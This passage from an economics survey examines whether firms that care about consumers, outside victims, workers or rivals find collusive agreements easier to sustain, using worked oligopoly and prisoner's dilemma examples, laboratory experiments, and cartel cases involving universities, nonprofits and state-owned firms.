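Even a weight of θ = 0.05 on consumers makes collusion considerably harder to sustain, because the concerned firm gives up output it values and gets no compensation. In the middle range, it would be better off competing. Between 0.60 and 0.70, more concern makes collusion easier, for much the same reason as in the mixed duopoly. A very concerned firm that competes produces so much that its last units are expensive to make, and equal quotas shift some of this production to the profit-maximizer. At θ = 0.70, the concerned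 firm's output falls from 0.418 to 0.339 and its rival's rises from 0.264 to 0.339. Total output is almost unchanged, so consumers lose little, and the concerned firm's profit increases. Above 0.70, the profit-maximizer becomes the firm that limits collusion, because its quota exceeds what it wants to produce.

When the goods are complements, the profit-maximizer's threshold becomes the binding one much earlier. The firms agree to raise output, partly to benefit consumers, and the profit-maximizer produces half of the increase even though it doesn't value that benefit. At γ = −0.5 and θ = 0.25, δ* is 0.78, compared with 0.54 when both firms have that level of concern. With independent goods and the same θ, the profit-maximizer refuses the agreement altogether because it already earns all it can in its own market.

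The results for equal quotas therefore partly reflect a poor way of dividing output. An agreement that would fail under equal quotas can survive if the firms bargain over the division instead. Neither rule is designed to minimize δ*, so firms that cared mainly about making an agreement last might do better than either set of figures suggests.

### A caring firm outside the cartel

A firm that cares about consumers can also affect collusion without taking part in it, as when a state-owned firm stays outside an agreement among profit-maximizing firms. Mota describes two papers on this case with differing results. Colombo (2016) finds that more public ownership of the outside firm may help the others collude. A public firm tends to produce a lot, so the private firms earn very little if their agreement breaks down, which discourages cheating. Correia-da-Silva and Pinho (2018) find that privatizing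 the public firm always makes collusion among private firms easier.

An outsider that cares about consumers can help a cartel. In one example, two profit-maximizers collude in the market with no costs, and a third firm chooses its best output each period. If the third firm also maximizes profit, it replaces half of any output the other two withdraw. Each cartel member then earns 1/18, less than the 1/16 it would earn under open competition, so the two have no reason to collude. An outsider with θ = 0.8 replaces only a sixth of the missing output. The higher price encourages it to expand, but each extra unit now lowers the price on fewer purchases, which weakens its main reason for producing. The cartel becomes worthwhile once θ exceeds about 0.59, and at θ = 0.8 it holds if δ is at least 0.70.

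The members don't gain much. Each earns 0.0041 per period instead of 0.0039, because the outsider has already pushed the price close to zero.

Suppose the government privatizes the outsider, which then maximizes profit. If it stays outside, the two-firm cartel collapses. If it joins, all three firms can collude when δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, which is easier than before. Privatization can therefore destroy a cartel or strengthen it, depending on whether the privatized firm joins. Colombo's result and Correia-da-Silva and Pinho's may differ for other reasons, but a regulator would have to settle this point before applying either one.

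### Firms that care about their workers

Pursuing a goal other than profit does not always make collusion harder. In *Cartel Size and Collusive Stability with Non-Capitalistic Players*, Delbono and Lambertini (2014) find that labour-managed firms, such as workers' cooperatives, collude more easily than profit-maximizers. They assume that each labour-managed firm maximizes its value added per worker, meaning its revenue minus a fixed cost, divided by the labour it uses.

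Let one worker make one unit, let the price be a − Q, and let each firm have a fixed cost F. Value added per worker is then

v = a − Q − F/q.

Hiring another worker spreads the fixed cost over more people but lowers the price. The best output is √F, whatever the other firms produce. If n firms collude, each cuts its output to √(F/n). The two sides of the comparison are

temptation = √F(√n − 1)²/√n

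punishment loss = √F(√n − 1)².

The punishment loss is √n times the temptation, so

δ* = 1/(1 + √n).

For two firms this is about 0.41, compared with 0.53 for profit-maximizers in the same market. It falls to 0.37 with three firms and 0.24 with ten, whereas it rises with the number of firms when all of them maximize profit.

A labour-managed firm has to share the revenue from extra sales among extra workers, so unlike a profit-maximizer, it gains from those sales only by spreading its fixed cost more thinly. But when the agreement collapses, every firm expands and the lower price reduces every worker's income. As the number of firms rises, that loss grows faster than the gain from cheating.

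When collusion breaks down, labour-managed firms, unlike firms that care about consumers, place no value on what buyers gain, and the low price hurts the workers whose income they are trying to raise. Delbono and Lambertini obtain this result for markets made up entirely of labour-managed firms, and leave open what happens when such a firm has to collude with a profit-maximizer.

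## Does concern about harm make restraint easier to sustain?

Firms that worry about the damage their output does find mutual restraint slightly easier to sustain than pure profit-maximizers do, and they have much more reason to want it. In the Cournot market with price 1 − Q and no costs, their critical discount factor δ* lies between 0.50 and 0.53, however much they worry. Concern makes more of a difference if the firms compete on price, or if the agreement requires less restraint than they would like.

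These results apply when the damage falls on outsiders, such as people who live near a polluting factory. Concern for a rival has a less predictable effect, because someone who cares about the rival may be unwilling to punish them for cheating.

### Benefits and damage in one number

Suppose total output Q does damage of Q²/2, and each firm gives this damage a harm weight h. Consumer surplus is also Q²/2, so the two concerns combine into one term:

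W = profit + θQ²/2 − hQ²/2 = profit + φQ²/2,

where φ = θ − h is the net weight. A firm with θ = 0.3 and h = 0.3 therefore behaves exactly like a pure profit-maximizer, although it cares about both buyers and victims. An organization with mixed motives, such as an AI laboratory that values its products' benefits and fears their risks, could have a φ of either sign.

The formulas for two equally concerned firms that choose quantities still hold with φ in place of θ, so

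δ*(φ) = (3 − 2φ)²/(17 − 24φ + 8φ²).

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a published model.

| φ | Total output, competing | Total output, agreeing | Temptation | Punishment loss | δ* | Gain from agreement, % of W^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 | 0.558 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.0156 | 0.0139 | 0.529 | 12.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.0222 | 0.0208 | 0.516 | 33 |
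| −1 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.0234 | 0.0225 | 0.510 | 56 |
| −2 | 0.286 | 0.167 | 0.0217 | 0.0213 | 0.505 | 104 |

As φ falls, δ* approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. A collapse of the agreement raises output more than one firm's cheating does, so concern about damage adds more to the loss from punishment than to the temptation to cheat. But the temptation also rises at first, because concerned firms agree on deeper output cuts, which gives each firm more to gain by cheating.

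The last column exaggerates how much more the agreement is worth. At φ = −1 the gain is 56 percent of the competitive payoff, partly because that payoff has fallen from 0.111 to 0.040. In absolute terms the gain rises by 62 percent, from 0.0139 to 0.0225. It peaks near φ = −1.1 and then declines a little, since very concerned firms produce little even without an agreement. The 62 percent rise is still far larger than the fall in δ*, which is less than 4 percent. In this market, concern about harm mainly gives firms a reason to make an agreement and does little to help them keep it.

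The agreement at φ = −1 also differs from an ordinary cartel because it lowers the firms' profits. Even when they compete, the firms produce less than the monopoly output of 1/2, so cutting total output from 0.40 to 0.25 lowers each firm's profit from 0.120 to 0.094. Both accept this loss because the damage falls from 0.080 to 0.031. An agreement reduces profit whenever φ is below about −0.21. Owners who want only profit would then like to end it, though they would welcome a cartel between firms that care about consumers.

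### Modest agreements are easier to keep

Firms that worry about harm can either restrain themselves more or make a given level of restraint more secure. Two firms with φ = −0.2 would ideally produce about 0.208 each, which requires a δ of at least 0.52 to sustain. If they instead produce 1/4 each, the target that pure profit-maximizers would choose, each firm gains only 0.005 by deviating and loses 0.013 in each period of punishment, so the minimum δ falls to 0.27. Firms that care about consumers, by contrast, soon find a target of 1/4 impossible to sustain.

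Firms with φ = −1 have the same advantage in partial collusion. At δ = 0.3, they can cut output by 22 percent of the competitive level, compared with 14 percent for pure profit-maximizers.

### Pollution in published models

The closest published result comes from Lambertini and Tampieri's model of two polluting firms. Pollution makes those firms less competitive under partial collusion but has no effect under full collusion.

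Lambertini and Tampieri describe the pollution result differently in their two versions. The working paper refers to a higher impact of production on pollution, which is a property of the technology, while the book chapter refers to including environmental damage in the firms' objectives, which concerns what the firms value. The two are equivalent if damage affects firms only through their objectives, because doubling the pollution per unit then has the same effect as doubling the weight on pollution.

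A simple variant of the worked example produces the same pattern. Let θ = 0, and suppose each firm counts a constant damage s for every unit that either firm makes. Its payoff is q₁(1 − Q) − sQ. Each firm produces (1 − s)/3 when competing and (1 − 2s)/4 under the agreement, which gives

temptation = (1 + 2s)²/64

punishment loss = (1 + 2s)²/72.

Their ratio does not depend on s, so δ* stays at 9/17 for any s below 1/2. The gain from the agreement is (1 + 2s)² times what it is without damage, so it nearly doubles at s = 0.2. When the firms compete, each ignores the damage that its rival cares about, and a larger s widens the gap between what they do and what they would agree to do.

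Partial collusion then becomes more restrictive. At δ = 0.3 the firms can still close 55 percent of the gap, but the gap is wider. They cut output to 24 percent below the competitive level when s = 0.2, compared with 14 percent when s = 0. Constant damage per unit can therefore produce an effect under partial collusion and none under full collusion, though Lambertini and Tampieri's result may have a different cause.

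They also found that the weights on consumers and pollution are complementary under partial collusion. This presumably means a cartel's output stays the same only if both weights rise together, as it does in the worked example when θ and h rise by the same amount.

The effect of environmental concern also depends on whose pollution a firm counts. *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2015) studies a single responsible firm that counts its own share of pollution and also cares about consumers. Concern about pollution lowers the firm's output, while concern for consumers raises it. In a large enough market the second effect is stronger, so the firm produces more than its competitors and earns higher profits. A firm can therefore care about the environment and still have a positive net weight.

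Counting only one's own pollution also makes an agreement less valuable. If each firm in the example counts s only for the units it makes itself, the damage works like an ordinary production cost. The threshold is still 9/17, but the gain from the agreement is multiplied by (1 − s)². At s = 0.2, the gain falls by 36 percent instead of nearly doubling. Each firm gets no environmental benefit from its rival's restraint because it doesn't count its rival's pollution.

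### When partners care about each other

Altruism towards the other party makes cheating less tempting, because cheating hurts the partner, but it also makes punishment less credible. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, pointed out that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayals.

A prisoner's dilemma with made-up numbers shows both effects. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player also gives the other's payoff a weight of α.

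Without altruism, a player who cheats gains 4 now and loses 5 in every later period, so the threshold discount factor δ* is 4/9, or about 0.44. At α = 0.1, the players value cheating at 10, cooperation at 6.6 and mutual defection at 1.1. The threshold falls to 0.38, so mild altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain.

Once the weight α that each player puts on the other's payoff exceeds 1/9, a player would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, because giving up 1 raises the other's payoff by 9. The threat to defect forever is then no longer credible. But until α reaches 2/3, each player would still cheat a cooperating partner, gaining 4 while the partner loses 6. Between 1/9 and 2/3, the threat therefore can't sustain cooperation.

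Whether cooperation lasts then depends on how the rivals respond to a betrayal. If they go back to playing as if they met only once, and both use the same strategy, each cooperates with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. That probability here is (9α − 1)/(3 + 3α).

| α | Chance of cooperating after a betrayal | δ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.38 |
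| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Above 2/3 | 1 | No threat needed |

When α is between 1/9 and 2/3, more altruism makes the agreement harder to sustain. More altruistic players are better off after a betrayal, so they have less reason to avoid one. At α = 0.6, cooperation requires more patience than it does between complete egoists. But losing the agreement would matter little at that point, because each player values it at 9.6 and the fallback at 9.3.

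This reversal depends on treating both players equally after one cheats. If the injured player could insist on defecting while the cheat cooperates, δ* at α = 0.2 would be 0.35 instead of 0.41. Both would be willing to play that way, since cooperating is the cheat's best reply to defection, but they would have difficulty agreeing on who cooperates.

Even in a single meeting, a more altruistic opponent can make cooperation less likely. According to *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), the effect depends on whether a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against another defector. If the gain against a cooperator is at least as large, as in the example (4 against 1), a more altruistic opponent makes cooperation more likely. Otherwise it makes cooperation less likely, at least when the players choose at random with probabilities that keep each other indifferent between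 cooperating and defecting.

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, compared altruists with moralists, who also consider what would happen if others acted as they do. They found that both altruism and morality can make cooperation harder to sustain in infinitely repeated interactions, and morality more so. In games where people mainly need to coordinate, however, morality can rule out inefficient outcomes that altruism cannot.

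### When only one partner would punish

Unequal costs and benefits can leave one partner willing to punish and the other not. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) covers this case for relatives, using their degree of relatedness r as the weight each puts on the other's payoff. For equal partners who can each pay c to give the other b, the threshold under a grim trigger is

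δ* = (c − rb)/(b − rc).

Suppose helping costs the helper c = 2 and gives the partner b = 3, and each partner places weight r on the other's payoff. If one failure to help ends cooperation permanently, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain mutual help falls from 0.67 at r = 0 to 0.25 at r = 0.5. Above r = 2/3, both partners help without any threat.

Now suppose helping Ben lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises his by 4, while helping Ann lowers Ben's payoff by 2 and raises hers by 3. Each gains 2 when both help. The threshold is 0.50 at r = 0 and 0.37 at r = 0.2. But at r = 0.3, Ann helps whatever Ben does, since 0.3 × 4 is more than 1. Ben still does better by not helping, so he accepts her help without returning it. The paper concludes that mutual cooperation fails at these intermediate values of r, and that the most cooperative outcome left is for one partner always to help and the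 other never to.

That conclusion is too strong if the partners can use a temporary punishment, because a partner who could never carry out a permanent punishment may still carry out a short one that restores mutual help. Suppose both withhold help for one period after any cheating and then resume, restarting the punishment if either breaks it. Ann is willing to withhold help once because doing so brings Ben's help back. In this example, mutual help lasts at r = 0.3 if δ is at least about 0.42.

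### Altruism and the willingness to punish

In all these games, players punish by withdrawing cooperation. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models a group whose members can also hurt one another directly, for example through criticism or exclusion, at some loss to themselves. Each person chooses how much effort e, from 0 to 1, to put into a shared project. The others see the result and decide whether to punish.

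Members have a level of unconditional altruism a, and they also value people more or less according to how much those people contribute. If λ is the strength of this second motive, which Hwang and Bowles call reciprocity, a member escapes punishment by contributing at least

e₀ = (λ − a)/(2λ).

More altruistic groups tolerate lower contributions. When a is as large as λ, even someone who contributes nothing goes unpunished.

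Hwang and Bowles found that the effect of altruism on contributions differs across three ranges. At low levels of altruism, people contribute so little that they are punished, and more altruism raises contributions. In the middle range, they contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so contributions fall as altruism rises. At high levels, people contribute more than they need to avoid punishment because they value the benefit to others, and contributions again rise with altruism.

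The decline can be steep. If λ = 0.2 and each unit of effort returns 0.2 to the person making it, solving the model gives a contribution of 0.50 when a = 0 and 0.20 when a = 0.12, the same amount selfish people would contribute if they faced no punishment. Contributions recover slowly as a rises further, and are still below 0.40 when a approaches 1.

Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Hwang and Bowles cite a study of American students by Carpenter and colleagues in which a one-standard-deviation rise in altruism reduced spending on punishment by 0.13 standard deviations. The effect is small and concerns willingness to punish, not whether cooperation breaks down. They also cite research in which Russian adults who contributed more punished low contributors less.

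The model may fit individuals better than firms. It assumes that people punish because they want to hurt free riders, even when punishing brings no later benefit. In one experiment that Hwang and Bowles cite, 60 percent of cooperators punished defectors in a game played only once. A board of directors might instead retaliate for strategic reasons, in which case the repeated game would describe its behavior better.

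### Consumers, outside victims and rivals

Consumers, outside victims and the rival enter the condition for δ* differently because they gain and lose at different times. A collapse affects consumers and outside victims more than one firm's cheating does. The rival loses from both the first act of cheating and the competition that follows.

To compare concern for outside victims with concern for the rival, suppose each firm puts a weight of 0.4 on one of these groups in addition to its own profit. For outside victims this means h = 0.4, and for the rival it means valuing a dollar of the rival's profit at 40 cents. The figures below assume that firms use the grim trigger in the market with price 1 − Q and no costs.

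| Whom each firm cares about | Gain from agreement, quantities | δ*, quantities | δ*, prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one else | 0.0139 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Consumers | 0.0017 | 0.558 | 0.893 |
| Outside victims | 0.0200 | 0.518 | 0.292 |
| The rival | 0.0054 | 0.508 | 0.300 |

When firms choose quantities, all four thresholds are close together. Only concern for outside victims makes an agreement worth more. A firm that cares about its rival already restrains itself when competing, so an agreement adds less.

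The differences are large under price competition. A price war drives the price to zero and output to 1, which causes the maximum damage to the outside victims the firms care about. Neither firm can stop it alone, because raising its own price only sends buyers to the rival. This prospect reduces δ* to 0.29, and to 0.16 at h = 1. So concern about harm can make an agreement much easier to keep when a breakdown would bring far more output than a single act of cheating.

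Concern for the rival helps sustain restraint under price competition for a different reason. A firm that cheats takes the rival's whole profit but counts 40 percent of that as a loss to itself. The threat of a price war remains credible because each firm would still undercut any price above zero. Hostility makes restraint harder to sustain. Under quantity competition, a firm that counts each dollar its rival loses as a 40-cent gain has a δ* of 0.58.

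### Climate coalitions

Countries that cut their emissions together face a similar problem, because each benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it joins them. Economists often ask how large a coalition can be before some member would do better outside. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) puts the limit at two or three members when countries are identical. It also covers countries of different sizes, where a country joins only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own. A country of 50 million would therefore stay out of a coalition of 300 million, because joining would sharply raise its own target per person while the others would do only slightly more in return.

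Altruism does not necessarily enlarge such a coalition. In an example with ten identical countries, each unit of emissions cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting e units costs a country e²/2. Coalition members choose their cuts to maximize the sum of their payoffs. If all ten are selfish, three can form a stable coalition and total cuts are 16. A member of that coalition is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a small change in what countries value can break it up.

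If each country now gives a weight of 0.1 to every other country's payoff, countries do more without a coalition, so a third member would do slightly better by leaving and the largest stable coalition shrinks to two. Total cuts still rise to about 22, because each country outside the coalition cuts 1.9 units instead of 1.

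## Do socially minded organisations collude less in practice?

There is little sign that organizations with a social purpose collude less than ordinary firms. In laboratory experiments, people often refuse to cooperate with a partner if doing so would hurt an outsider. But universities, state-owned companies and firms with respectable ratings for social responsibility have all belonged to agreements that restricted competition, one of which lasted more than thirty years. All this evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies and cases measured the weight θ that an organization put on consumers and then checked whether it colluded.

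In the models where firms choose quantities, social concern raises δ* too little for the change to show up in records of real cartels. It does much more to weaken the motive to collude, so organizations that care a great deal about consumers should seldom bother to form a cartel.

### Cooperating at an outsider's expense

Colluding sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which their cooperation harms buyers. Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, reports an experiment, run with Christoph Engel, that reproduces this situation. Pairs of participants at the University of Bonn played the game once, for money. Each received €5 if both cooperated and €2.45 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received €10 and the cooperator nothing. In some versions, a third person, who had no decision to make, lost €0.30, €2.10 or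 €4.80 if at least one of the two cooperated. The instructions did not mention markets, since participants who recognized a cartel might have refused to cooperate simply because cartels are illegal.

The players cooperated less when the outsider stood to lose more. The drop was statistically significant for the two larger losses but not for the loss of 30 cents. In a later round, the outsider lost money only if both players cooperated, so either player could prevent the harm alone, and even a loss of 30 cents then made a significant difference.

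The players might have defected only because they expected their partners to defect. To test this, the researchers paid them to guess how many others had cooperated, and the effect remained after controlling for these guesses. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014) attribute the effect to guilt in the published article, *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*.

The players gave up a lot to protect the outsider. Mutual cooperation earned a pair €5.10 more than mutual defection, while the outsider lost at most €4.80, so cooperation always raised the three people's total income. A real cartel lowers total income, because buyers lose more than the firms gain, so anyone with the same scruples would have a stronger reason to stay out of one. But the outsider in Bonn was a single person in the same laboratory who bore the whole loss, whereas a cartel's losses usually fall on many strangers.

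Other experiments are less encouraging. Zhurakhovska describes an earlier one by Engel and Rockenbach in which four insiders paid into a common fund while three outsiders looked on. The insiders did not contribute less when their contributions hurt the outsiders, and they may even have wanted to widen the earnings gap between the two groups. That game resembles collusion more closely in one respect, because the same people met repeatedly.

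Findings from experiments on tacit coordination also conflict, even between two versions of the same research. The working paper, *Tacit coordination in games with third-party externalities*, reports that harm to outsiders had only a limited effect. Most participants accepted a small gain for themselves at a large cost to others, and people who had been generous when deciding alone how to divide money often acted as if they were selfish once they had to coordinate. The published version, *Coordination with third-party externalities* (Bland and Nikiforakis, 2015), puts more emphasis on the size of the harm, reporting that participants were more willing to pay to avoid causing a large loss than a small one.

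The average can also hide differences between people. In *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022), a third party could suffer when both players cooperated. This risk particularly affected women prone to guilt, who cooperated less often. Men and women behaved alike when nobody else was at risk.

Decisions about cartels usually involve more than one person, and whether an organization acts on its members' scruples may depend on how it makes decisions. Zhurakhovska cites an experiment by Ellman and Pezanis-Christou in which two-person firms could harm an outsider through their production. Firms that averaged the two members' choices were less likely to cause harm than firms that required consensus or let one member decide.

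### Letting firms agree on a fair product

Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025), in *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, used a setting closer to a real market to test whether competitors would behave more responsibly if they could make agreements about responsibility. They ran three experiments with 368 participants in total at the University of Amsterdam. In each market, two participants acted as firms and a third as the consumer. Each firm chose between a "fair" good, which cost 15 to make, and an "unfair" good, which cost nothing to make but took 70 from a third party if the consumer bought it. The firms saw each other's choice and then set prices. The consumer valued either good at 80 and could buy one or neither.

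In half of the sessions, the firms could first negotiate over which type of good each would sell, but they could not discuss prices. The model predicts that only selfish firms would benefit from negotiating. Two selfish firms that can't negotiate would both sell the unfair good and compete its price down to cost. If they can negotiate, one switches to the fair good, and because their products now differ, both can charge more. Firms that care enough about the third party already sell the fair good, so an agreement changes nothing for them.

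The first experiment used another participant as the third party. In the second, the researchers bought carbon offsets unless the consumer chose the unfair good. The third experiment again used a participant, but the only agreement the firms could make was that both would sell the fair good. The table gives the percentage of markets with each outcome.

| Experiment | Could firms negotiate? | Consumer bought fair good | Both firms offered fair | Both firms offered unfair |
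|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant harmed | No | 65 | 43 | 13 |
| Participant harmed | Yes | 64 | 55 | 22 |
| Carbon offsets lost | No | 35 | 18 | 46 |
| Carbon offsets lost | Yes | 35 | 23 | 52 |
| Agreement on fair goods only | No | 71 | 45 | 13 |
| Agreement on fair goods only | Yes | 65 | 50 | 20 |

Negotiation did not significantly change how often consumers bought the fair good. In the first experiment, it led firms to offer the same type of good more often, whether fair or unfair, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. More surprisingly, in the third experiment, where firms could negotiate but could not agree to sell the unfair good, both firms offered it in 20 percent of markets, compared with 13 percent when they could not negotiate.

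How much participants cared about others mattered more. Before the market opened, each had made ten choices between a little more money for themselves and the equivalent of €8 for someone else. Those who gave up more were also more likely to offer the fair good when they acted as firms. In the first experiment, which had no negotiation, consumers bought the fair good in 80 percent of markets where both firms were from the more caring half of participants, and in 59 percent where both were from the less caring half.

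But caring firms did not always use negotiation well. Among pairs from the more caring half, the share of markets in which both firms offered the unfair good rose from 5 percent without negotiation to 16 percent with it. Only completely selfish pairs behaved roughly as the model predicts. Consumers bought the fair good from them in 63 percent of markets with negotiation and 20 percent without, but this comparison rests on 48 markets and is only weakly significant.

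The experiment can't show whether caring firms find it harder to keep up a cartel, because the researchers reshuffled the participants after every round and switched them between the roles of firm and consumer to prevent tacit collusion on prices. They did find one hint of collusion in the first experiment, where prices hardly moved when more pairs sold identical goods, even though competition should have pushed them down.

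The finding that firms became more alike is also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Participants met repeatedly within groups of eight, or six in the second experiment, and the main tests do not fully account for this. Gomez Martinez and colleagues point out that a stricter test would make significant results harder to obtain. This would not change their main finding of no effect, but it could weaken their significant findings.

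### Colleges that coordinated financial aid

In 1958 the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) formed what became known as the Overlap Group, and they kept their agreement on financial aid going for more than three decades. They agreed to award aid only for need, not merit. They also compared their assessments of students admitted by more than one member, so that a family would be asked to pay about the same at each university.

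The US Justice Department sued the eight Ivy League universities and MIT in 1991. The Ivy League universities settled at once, while MIT went to trial and lost. In 1993 a federal appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had given too little weight to the universities' social aims, and MIT and the government then settled.

As the appeals court described it, the group worked much like a repeated game. Members understood that breaking the rules would bring retaliation, so they seldom broke them. When Princeton began awarding $1,000 research grants for academic merit in 1986, the others complained that these were disguised scholarships, and Princeton ended the program. The universities could detect cheating easily because they shared information about the same students every year.

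The universities argued that the agreement served their mission because, without it, they would bid against one another for the most sought-after students and have less money left for poor ones. If this is true, some students paid more so that others could pay less, and a university that cared most about poor students might have valued the agreement for that reason. If it is false, the universities were running an ordinary cartel and describing it in terms of fairness. The fact that the agreement lasted is consistent with both explanations.

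Congress allowed a narrower form of cooperation in 1994. Under Section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act, universities that admitted students without regard to their ability to pay could agree on common principles for assessing need. Several of them formed the 568 Presidents Group in 1998. In January 2022 former students sued the members, claiming that their common approach had reduced aid and that the universities had favored wealthy applicants, which would disqualify them from the antitrust exemption. The exemption expired that September and the group dissolved soon afterwards. By early 2024, ten universities had agreed to pay a total of $284 million without admitting wrongdoing.

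This second case is weaker evidence on whether mission-driven rivals can sustain an agreement on their own, because the law permitted at least part of what the group did, so its members could cooperate openly. A settlement also reflects the cost and risk of a trial, so the payments do not show how much aid students lost, if any.

### Nonprofits and market power

The economist Tomas Philipson and the judge Richard Posner argue in *Antitrust in the Not-For-Profit Sector* (2006) that nonprofits have the same incentives to restrain trade as other firms, and that altruistic organizations benefit from market power even if they would otherwise sell below cost. A hospital that can charge insurers more, for example, has more money for free care, research or new buildings, all of which its managers may sincerely regard as worthwhile. The 2009 version of the paper makes the claim more cautiously, "under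 plausible assumptions and with possible exceptions" (Philipson and Posner, 2009).

The worked example only partly supports the claim, because the incentive to restrict output shrinks as θ rises and eventually reverses. Philipson and Posner's conclusion is most convincing for organizations that value their own spending on good causes rather than low prices for every buyer in the market, because the money from higher prices pays for that spending.

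Hospitals provide most of the evidence on how nonprofits use market power. In 1996 a federal judge allowed two nonprofit hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, to merge, partly because he expected boards of local business leaders to keep prices down. Other mergers give reason to doubt that expectation. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a nonprofit near Chicago, had raised its prices substantially after taking over another nonprofit hospital in 2000.

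These price increases are weaker evidence about collusion than they may seem. A merged hospital has one board, so it needs no threat of punishment to keep prices high. That board also weighs consumers' interests only once, whereas two separate organisations making an agreement would each weigh them.

In the market with no costs, two firms with θ = 0.4 charge 0.09 when they compete and 0.17 when they collude. If they merge and the new firm also has θ = 0.4, it charges 0.375. A merger can therefore raise prices a lot even when the firms care considerably about consumers and a cartel between them would have raised prices much less.

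It is hard to infer θ from an organization's legal form. In *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector*, Malani, Philipson and David write that economists have no accepted theory of how nonprofits behave, and that few empirical studies compare the competing theories. Nonprofit status restricts what an organization may do with its surplus but doesn't require it to keep prices low.

The term also covers very different bodies. Searing's *Charitable (Anti)Trust* surveys the use of antitrust law against professional associations, hospitals and educational institutions. A professional association may be a nonprofit while its members run businesses for profit. If it restricts competition among those members, that is weak evidence of how organisations behave when they care about their customers.

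### State-owned members of cartels

State-owned companies may be more likely to have a positive θ, since a government can instruct them to serve the public. Yet they have joined many cartels. Mota and colleagues list cases from Spain, Tunisia, Egypt, Hungary, France and Portugal, as well as two decisions by the European Commission. In the Spanish case, from 1997, a state-owned dairy company led the cartel.

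| Market | State-owned members | Years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air cargo | Three of the 11 fined carriers, each partly state-owned | 1999–2006 | European Commission, 2010 |
| Rail freight | Austria's ÖBB | 2004–2012 | European Commission, 2015 |
| French logistics | Geodis, part of the state railway, and Britain's Royal Mail | 2004–2010 | French competition authority, 2015 |
| Portuguese banking | The country's largest bank | 2002–2013 | Portuguese competition authority, 2019 |

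The air cargo carriers coordinated their surcharges for fuel and security. The Commission fined them about €799 million in 2010. A court annulled the decision on procedural grounds in 2015, and the Commission issued a new one in 2017, with fines of €776 million.

In the Portuguese case, which involved a looser arrangement, 14 banks exchanged information about their commercial terms. Sharing plans makes it easier to coordinate prices, but it does not prove that the banks agreed on prices. The authority fined them €225 million, though a Lisbon appeals court ruled in 2025 that the time limit for penalties had passed.

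The four arrangements in the table lasted between six and eleven years. Ferrés and Marcet (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct*, cite an average of five to six years for international cartels, so state-owned members at least did not make these four collapse early. But the table covers only a few detected cases, chosen because they involved public firms. It cannot show how many agreements such firms turned down, or how many fell apart before anyone noticed.

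It is also unclear whether these companies cared much about consumers. Governments own airlines and banks for many reasons, including jobs, national prestige and dividends, and in some of the companies the state was only one shareholder. Mota and colleagues show in their mixed-duopoly model that a cartel with a public firm can cut waste and even help consumers, but they cite the cases only as evidence that such cartels exist. Nobody has shown that customers of the air cargo carriers or the Portuguese banks benefited.

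### Social-responsibility ratings and price fixing

Ferrés and Marcet used a larger sample to study how price fixing relates to corporate social responsibility. They combined a database of international cartels with ratings of listed US companies from 1998 to 2016. The ratings add up a company's strengths and weaknesses in areas such as the environment, the local community and treatment of employees. They left out the scores for corporate governance and products, since cartels may also collude on product quality. Their final sample contained 80 companies that had belonged to 56 cartels.

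While a cartel was operating, its members' ratings followed a similar pattern to those of other companies in the same industry. If the ratings measured a concern for consumers that kept companies out of cartels, the members should have scored worse than their peers. Either the ratings are a poor measure of θ, or the differences in θ among large listed companies are too small to matter. Leaving out the product scores may also have removed the part of the ratings most closely related to how a company treats its customers.

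Undetected cartels also weaken the comparison. Ferrés and Marcet cite an estimate that authorities detect only 10 to 30 percent of cartels, so some of the companies used as innocent peers were probably fixing prices too. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

After a cartel broke up, its members took on more positive social responsibility initiatives. The increase equalled 75 percent of the sample average and persisted after the authorities announced the fines. Larger companies increased their efforts more, while companies short of cash did little. Companies that acted early in the investigation later received lower fines, while those that waited received higher ones. Sales fell less at companies that had made such efforts. Ferrés and Marcet interpret this pattern as an attempt to limit the damage from exposure.

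Many cartel members improved their ratings because they had been caught, which creates a risk of reverse causation. A researcher who looked only at average ratings over the whole period might find that cartel members scored well and wrongly conclude that responsible companies are more likely to collude.

The end of the cartel may also have raised the ratings by making the market more competitive. Gomez Martinez and colleagues cite Flammer's finding that companies did more for social responsibility when lower tariffs exposed them to foreign competition. The studies they review disagree on whether competition generally has this effect, but this explanation would fit another finding by Ferrés and Marcet, that companies in more competitive industries responded more strongly after a breakup. Fear of bad publicity and renewed competition could both have contributed, and the timing alone isn't enough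 to tell their effects apart.

Low detection rates make it hard to compare groups using any list of known cartels. Suppose 100 pairs of profit-maximizers form 40 cartels, while 100 pairs of socially concerned firms form 20. If the authorities catch 10 percent of the first group's cartels and 20 percent of the second's, the list will include four from each group. The socially concerned firms would seem to collude just as often, even though they form half as many cartels.

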